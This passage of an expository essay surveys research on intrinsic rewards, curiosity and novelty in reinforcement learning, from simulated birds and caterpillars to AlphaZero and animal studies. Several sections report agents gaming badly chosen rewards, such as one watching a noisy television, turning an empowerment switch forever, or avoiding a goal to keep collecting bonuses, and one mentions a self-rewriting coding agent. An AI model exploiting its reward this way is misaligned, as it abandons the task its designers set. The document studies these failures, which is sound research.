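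The list of candidates always includes a reward for eating worms and nothing else, so the best reward on the list can't do worse than that one. Another reward may do better because the agent has to learn from the reward it's given. Suppose an agent stands at the closed end of a straight corridor, with food eight squares away that it can't see. A reward for food alone gives it no reason to prefer either direction until it has found some. If it steps forwards or backwards at random, it will need 72 steps on average to reach the food, counting the times it bumps into the wall behind it. If it prefers squares it hasn't visited, it will need eight.

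Singh and colleagues offer this as a model of evolution. Natural selection is the search process and reproductive success is the objective. Each animal is born with a set of rewards but has to learn for itself where the food is. They expect selection to build in rewards for whatever helps in most of the environments an animal might be born into, while the animal learns the details of its own. Animals could therefore come to explore and play for their own sake, even though selection favoured these behaviours only because they aided reproduction. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that animals and young children don't learn to like exploring by finding food that way.

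On this view, hunger and curiosity differ only in how closely they are related to reproductive success. Sex is more closely related to it than childhood play is, but both only tend to precede it. Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would have more descendants if she wanted only descendants, but someone who understands it less well does better if she also wants food and sex. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) reports that Samuelson and Swinkels also discuss the fear of snakes. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after being told it is harmless. This fear protects them because they sometimes misidentify snakes, and a mistake could kill them before they learn from it.

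### Playing with empty boxes

In the first of their two experiments, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with two boxes in different corners. To eat, the agent has to find a closed box, open it and take the food on the next step, before it escapes. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. The boxes stay in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners differ between worlds. The researchers tried 54,000 candidate rewards, which could depend on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

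In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, with no food for the first 10,000. The best reward gave it 0.5 for having just eaten if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. A hungry agent lost 0.05 on most steps but only 0.01 when it had just opened a box. It therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and already knew the way between them when the food appeared. It ate more over its lifetime than an agent with the best reward based only on eating.

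The agent also ran back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. Some other candidate rewards made the agent open boxes even more often, but then it didn't stop to eat.

The agent in this experiment values opening boxes for its own sake, since it keeps opening them even when it gets no food. It opens the same two boxes again and again, so it doesn't value novelty. Its goals are open-ended only in the sense that it values a second thing for its own sake.

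### A bird that can't see its food

Novelty itself became valuable in the second experiment. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. It builds a model of its world by counting what has followed each action in each situation, and it can plan any number of steps ahead. But it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal, so its model predicts the worm's location poorly.

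The bird's internal reward has two parts, and the researchers searched for the best weight on each. The food part is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The recency part is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action from the same square. It is 0 if the bird last did so one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago and 0.9 if ten steps ago.

The best weights were 0.147 on food and 0.989 on recency. With these weights, an action the bird hasn't taken for ten steps earns about six times as much reward as eating a worm. The bird ate an average of 409 worms in a lifetime of 10,000 steps, compared with 61 for a bird that moved at random and about one for a bird rewarded only for food.

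Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same experiment for 200,000 steps and added a more capable agent, which keeps track of where the worm could be:

| Agent | Weight on food | Weight on recency | Worms eaten per step | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for food alone | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | About 116,000 |
| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | About 167 |
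| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | About 13 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | – | – | 0.1153 | About 9 |

The bird that wanted only food did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. Its model led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it tended to check the same place over and over while the worm lay somewhere else. It could plan without limit, but planning with a bad model made it more persistent in its mistake. A strong liking for actions it hadn't taken recently got it out of the corridor, although its model was no better.

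The agent at the bottom of the table also searches one corridor after another, but only because it wants worms. When it finds a corridor empty, it infers that the worm is in another and goes there. It ate about 55 per cent more than the bird with the best internal reward, so understanding the situation better helped more than a taste for novelty did.

### How far ahead the agent can plan

Sorg and colleagues also tested what happens to the value of novelty as an agent becomes more capable by degrees. They used the same three corridors, but this time the bird could see the worm from anywhere. What limited it was the number of steps it could plan ahead, which they varied from 0 to 9. A bird with planning depth *d* gives each action *a* in situation *s* the value

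Q<sub>*d*</sub>(*s*, *a*) = the average of [reward + 0.99 × the best Q<sub>*d*−1</sub> available next],

where the average is over what might happen next according to its model, and Q<sub>0</sub> is always zero. It then takes the action with the highest value and chooses at random if several are equal.

The bird sometimes has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If a bird rewarded only for eating can plan three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, it foresees no reward from any action, so it wanders at random even though it can see the worm. If it is also rewarded for actions it hasn't taken recently, it moves through the corridors systematically until the worm is close enough to plan a route.

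Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth, then measured the results over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. The internal reward made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan moves at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference at depths 8 and 9, because a bird rewarded only for food already behaved perfectly. At the depths in between, the best internal reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

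Valuing novelty for its own sake therefore most helped a bird of middling ability, because a very limited agent couldn't make use of it and a very capable one didn't need it. Sorg and colleagues suggest that the same pattern might appear with other kinds of limits and in other worlds.

### Limits that call for caution

Some limits call for the opposite of curiosity. In another of their experiments, two neighbouring squares are in a dark room, and the agent can't tell which one it is on. If it wants only food, it keeps entering the room and coming out on the side where it entered, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

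The search again tried different weights on several possible rewards. The best combination put 0.267 on food, −0.963 on situations in which the agent's predictions had recently been wrong, and 0.047 on actions it had seldom tried. This last, small reward encouraged the agent to learn about its world at first and faded as it gained experience. The agent learned to avoid the dark room and take the long way round. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when rewarded only for food and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room. Whether or not the agent had feelings, its strongest motive was to avoid situations it had recently predicted wrongly, which Sorg compares to anxiety.

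The same weights also worked in a world where a large fan blew the agent away from its food. With them, the agent got 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 when rewarded for food alone and 0.0806 with weights chosen for that world. So the reward helped in more than one layout, although the researchers designed both worlds to confuse the same kind of agent.

The best goal for a limited agent can also contradict the designer's objective. In his thesis, Sorg describes a grid world with worms in one corner and fish in another. Under the designer's objective, a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lifetimes of different lengths.

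For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm. An agent with that lifespan could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so it did better if it never tried. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward made fish attractive and worms unpleasant, which kept the agent from eating its bait. Neither reward was richer or more open-ended than the original objective, but each suited the agent's lifespan and way of learning.

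### Whether a capable agent would still benefit

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from an internal reward that differs from the objective, and they conclude that such rewards will have less opportunity to help as more capable agents become available. In his thesis, Sorg says outright that unlimited agents gain nothing. This is true almost by definition, because a designer who could choose any behaviour would choose the one that did best by her objective, and no change of reward could improve on it. The effect of making a limited agent more capable is less certain, since the curve for planning depth comes from a simulated bird with nine squares to explore.

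The worlds in these experiments are so small that an agent can easily keep track of every possible situation. The bird that tracks where the worm could be has to remember which of three places it has checked, which gives only eight combinations. With 30 places, there would be more than a billion. A planner that treated each combination separately would soon run out of memory, but the recency reward would still require storing only the time since the agent last took each action at each square. Curiosity might therefore help an agent in a large world even if it didn't help in a small one.

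No real agent is likely to outgrow the real world in this way. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that no real program can always choose the best action in a non-trivial environment, because it usually can't finish the calculation before something else happens. Sorg likewise thinks the real world is "too large to model or learn exactly". Even a superintelligence would therefore be limited, and if it also had equally clever rivals, it might resemble the bird that can see only three steps ahead.

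But a limited agent doesn't have to want novelty. The agent that tracked the worm was also limited, because it was a program running on a real computer, and it managed without a desire for novelty. An agent could keep rough notes on where it had looked, or estimate what another search would be worth, and explore only as a means to its other goals. The simulations don't compare these methods in a world too large for exact tracking. They show that a taste for novelty can make up for certain weaknesses, but not that it's the most efficient way for a highly capable agent to do so.

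An agent can also be capable in some ways and not others. The bird that couldn't see the worm could plan without limit, but a liking for novelty helped it proportionally more than it helped any of the shallow planners, because this bird had been catching almost nothing. An AI system that was brilliant at planning but poor at noticing what its model left out might benefit from curiosity in the same way.

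These results also don't directly predict how an agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent, because the researchers searched for the best reward again at every planning depth. No bird kept its old reward while its planning improved. Suppose a bird evolved a love of novelty when it could plan only four steps ahead, then learned to plan nine. The love of novelty would no longer help it to eat, but according to the argument for goal preservation, the bird would have no reason of its own to give it up. Selection would remove it only if it reduced the bird's food enough to matter. A strong love of novelty would probably do this by causing detours, but a weak one might survive for a long time, so intelligent animals could be curious because their less intelligent ancestors needed to be.

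### Rewards that a search can design more freely

The recency reward did well partly because the researchers chose it, expecting it to lead to systematic exploration, and the search only had to find its weight. In the one experiment whose world they didn't build, an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The candidate rewards in that experiment were for finishing and for the height of the tip. Rewarding height helped, but the search could not have found a use for novelty because none of the candidates rewarded it.

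Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, searched a far wider range of internal rewards. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's whole history, including its past payoffs. The agent starts each lifetime knowing nothing and learns only from this reward. The researchers then adjust the network slightly in the direction that would have increased the agent's total lifetime payoff, and they repeat this over many lifetimes. These gradual adjustments replaced the exhaustive search of the earlier work, which *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) had described as impossible to use on larger problems.

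In one experiment, the agent has 200 attempts to find an invisible goal, which stays in the same place throughout the agent's lifetime but moves in the next. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back there without exploring further. Nobody had programmed it to reward novelty, so this partly answers the objection about hand-picked rewards. Two standard hand-designed curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal, which hindered the agent.

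The network also learned when curiosity was not useful. In another experiment, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values in each lifetime. The network encouraged the agent to try A and C, then to keep choosing the better of the two. It discouraged the agent from trying B, whose value was as uncertain as C's but could never be the highest.

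The closest thing to boredom appeared when payoffs changed during the agent's lifetime. The values of A and C swapped every 250 attempts, and a few attempts before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent for choosing the object that was still better. The agent's choices became less predictable, and it adapted more quickly to the swap.

Like the ideal learners in the theorems, an agent with such a reward explores only while exploring is likely to help. During the early attempts, the agent does pursue novelty as an end, since its reward comes from visiting new places and it knows of no other purpose. But a search that can shape the reward freely seems to produce curiosity that ends when it is no longer useful. The bird may have kept seeking novelty because the worm never stopped moving and because the bird's reward could not depend on what it already knew.

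Passing on a learned ability can work better than passing on a reward. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with RL², which trains a network across many lifetimes to adapt its own behaviour and passes on that ability. RL² did better on the original task because its agents didn't have to start from nothing. But when the researchers reversed the controls, so that left meant right and up meant down, the inherited behaviour worked poorly, while the learned reward could still train a new agent. The reward could also train agents that used a different learning method. Building in a liking for new places, whether by design or by natural selection, may therefore be most useful when the bodies and circumstances of future agents are hard to predict.

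*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) presents another method for learning an internal reward across many tasks, meant to help agents that rarely receive ordinary rewards. A survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), groups the methods of Sorg and Zheng with others in which one process adjusts the reward that another learns from.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, returned to a small set of understandable drives and tested them on a task not used in the search. His agents could need to see new views, pick things up, drop them, and open or close doors and boxes. The search set how strongly each need counted, how much an action relieved it and how quickly it grew back. In the selected reward, only the need for new views grew back within an attempt. The other needs rewarded only the first pickup, drop and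 opening.

On the new task, agents with this reward learned better than agents that had only the task's own reward or an added bonus for novelty. But only 4 of 20 mastered it, while all 20 agents did so with a reward that a person had designed around the task's keys and locked doors. Metoyer then gave new agents a button that satisfied every need at once, which hadn't existed during the search. On one of the original tasks, their average success rate over all of training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, below that of agents without built-in drives. So drives that a search has shaped to serve an objective can lead agents away from it when circumstances change. Metoyer's tasks are simple and each search ran only once, so other searches might find drives that work better under such changes.

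### Habituation and dissatisfaction

People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they would like to have. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward problem to ask whether these habits might help an agent to learn. Their agents receive the internal reward

*w*<sub>1</sub>*r* + *w*<sub>2</sub>(*r* − Q) + *w*<sub>3</sub>(*r* − *ρ*),

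where *r* is the actual payoff, Q is what the agent currently expects from the action it took, and *ρ* is a fixed level to which it aspires. The researchers searched for the weights and the aspiration level that brought the agent the highest total of actual payoffs.

The middle term produces habituation. Suppose an agent's internal reward consists only of that term, with a weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and the agent receives the same payoff of 1 every time it repeats some action. Its internal reward starts at 1 and falls towards 0.09 as it comes to expect the payoff.

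The last term makes the agent dissatisfied with any reward below its aspiration level. Suppose that level is 0.1, every option starts with an estimated value of zero, and the agent tries an action that gives no reward. That action now has a negative estimate, while the untried ones are still at zero, so the agent will try one of those next. Singh and colleagues found the same effect in their experiment with boxes. The best reward based only on eating included a small penalty for being hungry, which made the agent explore more efficiently.

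In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, agents with these extra terms learned faster and collected considerably higher payoffs than agents that responded only to actual payoffs. The advantage was large where payoffs were rare or changed over time. The agents with the extra terms were also less "happy", if we accept the researchers' simplifying assumption that an agent's happiness at any moment is its internal reward.

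Dissatisfaction can make an agent explore without giving it a new goal. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which of two equally long lives has the higher total, as Sorg notes when he makes a similar adjustment. An agent with an aspiration level but no habituation therefore still wants what the objective rewards. It tries new things because familiar ones fall short of that level, and it would stop if it found something good enough. Habituation does change the agent's goal, because the same payoff is worth less once the agent expects it.

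Both habits can go wrong. An agent whose aspiration level is too high is never satisfied with what it finds, and it performs worse. Agents also did badly when many of their options were almost equally good. They stayed dissatisfied with all of them and collected no more than they would have otherwise.

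## Experiments with artificial curiosity and novelty search

The simulated bird could tell which actions it hadn't taken recently because its world had only nine squares. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so by that measure everything it sees is new. To make such a robot explore, designers need another way to decide what is worth looking at. Some of the measures they have tried make an agent explore less than it would have without them.

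### Rewarding surprise and rewarding progress

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the usual way to build curiosity into a learning system. The agent maximises a weighted sum, *αr*<sub>int</sub> + *βr*<sub>ext</sub>, where *r*<sub>ext</sub> is the reward for the task and *r*<sub>int</sub> is a reward for something like novelty. If *β* is zero, the agent has no task and only explores.

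One common choice for *r*<sub>int</sub> is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake. Familiar places become predictable and stop paying, so the agent should move on. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, writes this reward as

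*r* = L(old model) − L(new model),

where L is the total error on a stretch of observations, and the new model differs from the old by one step of learning.

Suppose an agent can watch three screens, each of which shows black or white at every visit. The first is always black, the second changes at random, and the third follows a pattern that the agent can learn. We can measure the agent's error in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of 1 bit. Suppose its error on the third screen halves at each visit.

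| Screen | Error on the first four visits | Total reward for error, 100 visits | Total reward for progress, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always black | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | About 2 | About 1 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error does best by watching the random screen forever. An agent rewarded for progress gets no reward from that screen, where its predictions never improve, or from the black one, where they are already perfect. It watches the third screen until it has learned the pattern and then has no reason to stay. This is close to Yudkowsky's standard for human boredom, by which an activity is new only if we can still learn something from it.

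Csaky's version tests both the old and new models on observations collected after the learning step. The agent therefore can't earn a reward by memorising a run of random colours, since that won't help it predict the next run. The drawback is that the reward for learning something arrives only after the agent has collected enough later observations to test it.

Csaky treats learning progress as a "single core objective" for both people and machines. He argues that what an agent can be curious about depends on what it can sense, understand and do. A person a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. If an agent's senses or memory limit its progress, it has a reason to improve them. Csaky expects an agent driven by learning progress to take up mathematics and physics because they help it predict further ahead.

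If Csaky is right, a more capable agent would have more varied interests, but all of them would serve one unchanging final value. Such an agent would be the borderline case of a single-minded optimiser that wants only to learn. Csaky's paper is a research proposal, and it lists results that would count against his view, such as an agent that never spends resources on better senses even when they would clearly help it.

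### The noisy television

In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and rewarded an agent for its prediction errors. One of the agent's actions changed the channel at random. The agent could never predict the next image, so it tended to stay and change channels instead of exploring the maze.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) reproduces the problem in a world small enough to check by hand. Eight positions lie in a row. The agent starts at one end, and the only real reward, worth 1, is at the other. The television is at the second and third positions, where a "watch" action sends the agent to either one with equal probability. An episode lasts eight steps. The agent also receives a curiosity reward of *η*/2 times the distance between where it expected to be and where it ended up.

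With *η* = 4, a wrong guess at the television gives the agent 2 units of reward. The agent guesses wrongly half the time, so watching yields an average of 1 per step, the same as the real reward. The television is one step from the start and the real reward is seven steps away, so the agent can collect about 7 units in an episode by watching and only 1 or 2 by walking to the far end. Lidayan and colleagues found that whenever *η* was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch television and collected almost no real reward.

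The agent has found the best way to get what it was built to maximise, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standard, though human observers would probably call it bored or broken long before its reward ran out. Better planning wouldn't stop it from watching the television and might help it find the television sooner. Lidayan and colleagues expect more powerful learning algorithms to become better at exploiting badly chosen rewards. An agent can therefore place final value on surprise and still spend all its time watching one screen, much like Yudkowsky's imagined mind that replays a single experience.

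Burda and colleagues later designed a reward called random network distillation, which depends on how unfamiliar the current image is rather than whether the agent could have predicted it. A television with only a few channels therefore soon stops being rewarding. But Lidayan and colleagues point out that a screen with an endless supply of new images could keep such an agent watching forever. Rewards for gaining information have a similar weakness in a world full of learnable but useless facts.

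*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes another trap, which affects agents rewarded for empowerment, roughly the amount of control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. If the agent chooses at random among its actions, empowerment is the uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. A square in a maze with four exits gives log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. A television that shows one of 16 random images whatever the agent does gives 4 − 4 = 0 bits, so the agent ignores it. But a switch with 16 settings gives 4 bits, and the agent may spend all its time turning it. Two empowerment-seeking agents that can talk might likewise exchange arbitrary messages forever, as long as each can predict how the other's reply depends on its own message.

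Belikov thinks that every reward based on information has some trap of this kind. Redesigning the agent probably won't remove them all, in his view, so he suggests changing its circumstances. Even people who are addicted to video games eventually have to stop and eat. If an agent's controls became unreliable when its energy ran low, it would have to leave the switch to recharge, and rivals might take the switch while it was away. He hasn't yet tested this, and he warns that rivals might agree to keep one toy each. Even if the agent's behaviour became more varied, the variety might be instrumental, because the agent might recharge only to return to the switch.

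### When an added reward helps

Lidayan and colleagues explain why such rewards succeed or fail by dividing the value of an agent's situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its present position if it had learned nothing. The value of information, as in decision theory, is what its knowledge adds to that. An added reward helps when it directs the agent towards either kind of value that it would otherwise underestimate, and misleads when it directs the agent towards something else. For example, watching the noisy television produces plenty of prediction error but no information that could increase later reward.

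Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a reward of 21 at every step. A nearby bush has a one-in-ten chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Each move between the plants subtracts 5 from its reward, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the caterpillar stays on the weed, its expected total discounted reward is 21/0.05 = 420. If it tries the bush once and returns to the weed only if the bush gives nothing, the expected total is 600.

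Many learning algorithms would miss this because they compare fixed plans and don't allow for changing the plan after learning something. Staying at the bush whatever it contains is worth only 280, so a caterpillar using such an algorithm never leaves the weed. A bonus for visiting new places could correct the error. A perfect planner wouldn't need the bonus, just as the birds that could plan furthest ahead didn't.

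A penalty for surprise, like the one that kept an agent out of the dark room, can also help or mislead. It would keep a driverless taxi away from swerving cars, but if it also counted changing advertisements as surprises, the taxi would take needless detours around Times Square.

Lidayan and colleagues keep a bonus from dominating the agent's behaviour by rewarding changes in a running score. If *φ* is the score and *γ* the discount factor, the extra reward at each step is *γφ*(now) − *φ*(one step ago). Over a lifetime these rewards largely cancel out. Lidayan and colleagues prove that for a system that is learning how to learn, rewards of this form never change which learning method is best, and that no other form can guarantee this in every case. For an ordinary learner they add two conditions, that the score never falls and that it has an upper limit. Then, as the score levels off, the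 best behaviour under the combined reward gets arbitrarily close to the best behaviour for the task alone.

In one test, an agent faces 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The agent also receives a bonus based on a score, which is the number of different levers it has tried. With a discount factor of 0.9, once it has tried all 100, the bonus is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 at every step, whichever lever it pulls, so the bonus no longer affects its choices. This agent tried more levers than one without a bonus and still settled on the rewarding lever. Another agent, which received a bonus for varying its last ten pulls, kept leaving the rewarding lever to pull others and got less reward.

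A second test used a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When the researchers rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the flag at the top, because reaching the flag would have ended the bonuses. When they based the score on the greatest distance it had reached so far, it learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus. A similar change fixed the agent that watched television. Its new score depended partly on the highest accuracy its model of the world had ever reached, and watching random images could not keep raising that.

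These are small problems, and harmless bonuses can be difficult to use in larger ones. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier methods for keeping bonuses harmless in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. None did better than plain random network distillation, which has no such safeguard.

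One method lets the agent collect bonuses throughout an episode, then cancels them with a penalty at the end. Because the agent discounts later rewards, the penalty has to grow with the length of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling bonuses worth 1 at the start takes a penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored. Another method gradually reduces the bonus to zero halfway through training. Those agents did well early on, but their scores fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

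Forbes and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the curiosity bonus only when it would make an action that is worse for the game's score look better, or a better one look worse. A version that gradually phased in these corrections did better than random network distillation over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). So agents in a game this hard seem to benefit from curiosity for most of their training, even when the designer makes sure it never overrides the score.

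### Searching for novelty without an objective

A search can also reward agents for behaving in new ways, regardless of how well they perform. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) by evolving controllers for simulated robots that had to reach a goal in a maze. An ordinary search kept the robots that finished nearest to the goal. This was misleading in the harder of two mazes, because a dead end ran close to the goal and the correct route led away from the goal at first.

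Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal. It scored each robot by the average distance between where it finished and the nearest places where other robots had finished, including some from earlier generations. Once many robots had ended up in the dead end, robots that stopped there scored low, and the search favoured those that went elsewhere. In 39 of 40 runs, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal, while the ordinary search did so in 3.

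One objection to novelty search is that there are usually far too many ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search failed in nearly every run, as did the ordinary search. Novelty search had worked largely because the maze walls left few new places to go except further along the route. The designers' choice of what to compare also matters. Recording only which of a hundred regions of the maze a robot finishes in gives a hundred possible results. Recording ten features of its behaviour, each at one of ten levels, gives ten billion, and most of them may be useless.

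Later systems therefore tend to combine novelty with some measure of quality. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses a language model to write software and can rewrite its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and chooses which one to modify next, favouring those that score well on programming tests and those with few descendants. It may therefore choose a mediocre version, which could lead to a better one. On a benchmark of real software problems, its success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

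Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed. Without the archive, each change had to build on the latest version, and the system improved very little, since one bad change could spoil everything that followed. When only the original program could make changes, the system improved but fell well short of the full version. Both the archive's variety and the self-modification therefore contributed.

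In both experiments, the exploring took place outside the individual agent, as with the virtual assistant that Jiang and colleagues discuss. The search kept unusual candidates, which in Zhang's system was a way to get higher scores on a fixed set of tests. Neither experiment gave an agent a desire for novelty. A robot in the maze ran the controller it had inherited, and the coding program worked on the task it was given.

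### A single goal and superhuman play

AlphaZero, a program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, had no bonus for novelty. It learned chess, shogi and Go separately by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its only objective was the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

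It explored all the same, mostly by thinking. Before each move, it examined possible continuations and chose which to look at next by a score that we can write, slightly simplified, as

Q + *c* × P × √N/(1 + *n*).

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is a neural network's initial estimate of how promising the move is, *n* is how often the program has examined it, N is the total number of examinations, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and N is 100. One move has an average of 0.6, a P of 0.5 and 80 examinations, so it scores about 0.66. Another has an average of 0.5 and a P of 0.3, but the program has examined it only 14 times, so it scores 0.7 and the program examines it next. The second term shrinks as *n* grows, so the program spends little more time on a move that keeps doing badly.

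During training, AlphaZero also added random noise to P at the start of each search and sometimes chose its moves partly at random, so it tried moves it would otherwise have dismissed. Like Thompson sampling, these methods serve the agent's objective without making novelty part of it. Silver's team selected them because they helped the program win.

AlphaZero is good evidence that an agent with one simple objective can become superhuman at something and discover a great deal along the way. But it had advantages that most agents lack. It was given the rules, so it could simulate lines of play without risk, and every game ended in a clear result. Self-play also gave it an opponent that improved as fast as it did, so it didn't need curiosity to find harder problems. It could only play board games, so it is much weaker evidence about agents that are capable in many kinds of environment.

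### Larger networks explore differently

These systems differ in too many ways to show how capability alone affects exploration. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues, 2025) came closer by varying only the size of a neural network. The study used recurrent networks, which have a kind of memory because they carry information from one step to the next. The networks had 48, 64, 80, 96, 192 or 576 hidden units, which store and process this information, and the researchers trained 30 networks of each size.

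The task was a restless bandit problem with four options whose payoffs drifted over time. Each network trained on 50,000 episodes of 300 choices each. It learned only from the payoffs, with no bonus for curiosity or for varying its choices. The researchers then froze the networks and tested them on three sets of payoffs that had also been used with 31 people. Each person played one set.

To find out how the networks explored, the researchers fitted a statistical model to their choices. It gives each option the value

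*μ* + *Φσ* + *ρ*H,

where *μ* is the payoff a good learner would expect, *σ* is its uncertainty about that payoff, and H measures how often the agent has recently chosen the option. A positive *Φ* means that the agent favours options it is unsure about, which psychologists call directed exploration. A positive *ρ* means that it tends to repeat itself whatever the payoff. A further number, *β*, says how consistently it chooses the option with the highest value, so a low *β* means more random exploration.

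| | 48 units | 576 units | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed exploration (*Φ*) | No clear evidence of any | 0.80 | 1.48 |
| Consistency of choice (*β*) | 0.118 | 0.163 | 0.168 |
| Choices that switched option | 15% | 12.9% | 29% |
| Total payoff missed, compared with always choosing the best option | 1,394 | 1,209 | 1,390 |

Directed exploration increased with network size, but it was clearly above zero only in the largest networks. For them, 10 extra points of uncertainty about an option's payoff were worth 8 extra points. Random exploration decreased as size increased. In a choice between two options that differed in value by 10 points, a network with the smallest group's average *β* would choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the largest group's.

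The larger networks switched options less often, but uncertainty guided their switches more. Whether they explored more therefore depends on the measure, and an experimenter who counted only switches would have concluded that capability reduces exploration.

The evidence that size improved performance is weaker. The largest networks missed less payoff on average, but the difference between the groups was inconclusive. Across all 180 networks, those with more directed exploration did somewhat better (a correlation of −0.3 with the payoff missed), but the 576-unit networks alone showed no clear relationship. Flimm and colleagues also retrained two of the largest networks because they had performed extremely badly, which makes that group look more reliable than it was at first. More hidden units also give a network more capacity for this one task, which is very different from making it more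 intelligent in general.

The larger networks became more like people in their directed and random exploration, but they were more inclined than people to repeat a choice regardless of its payoff, with an average *ρ* of 15.9 compared with 10.9. People switched more than twice as often as the largest networks, without clearly earning more or less. People who explored uncertain options most tended to do worse than those who explored them moderately.

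Payoffs were the networks' only reward for exploring, so the increase in directed exploration is evidence that greater capacity can make an agent better at exploring for a fixed goal, but not that the larger networks had come to value information for its own sake. The people's behaviour is harder to interpret. Flimm and colleagues suggest that people may have been looking for a pattern in the payoffs, which would be sensible in most real situations, although this task had no pattern. Or they may have switched partly out of curiosity.

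## Comparative studies and experiments on animals

The people who kept switching options in Flimm and colleagues' task may have been curious, or they may have been looking for a pattern that would increase their rewards. Psychologists faced the same uncertainty about animals a century ago. Most of them explained behaviour with a short list of drives, such as hunger, thirst, pain, sex and care of the young, so they assumed that a rat searching an unfamiliar cage was trying to satisfy one of these. Experiments with rats and monkeys weakened this view by showing that animals will work, and even accept electric shocks, for a chance to explore. It is much harder to tell whether more intelligent species are keener to explore.

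### Exploration as a drive of its own

The psychologist Robert Woodworth argued in 1918 that animals are born ready to be active and to explore. According to a history of the subject by Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), he anticipated Robert White's 1959 view that animals spend much of their time trying to affect their surroundings, and that hunger and the other drives interrupt this activity more often than they cause it.

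People who kept laboratory rats had noticed that exploration could interrupt other drives. A hungry rat would ignore food until it had inspected a rearranged nest box, and a sexually vigorous male in an unfamiliar place might explore for ten minutes before trying to mate. Henry Nissen, at Columbia University, used an electrified grid to measure the tendency to explore. *Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) reprinted Nissen's experiment alongside others that used the same grid to measure hunger, thirst, sex and maternal care.

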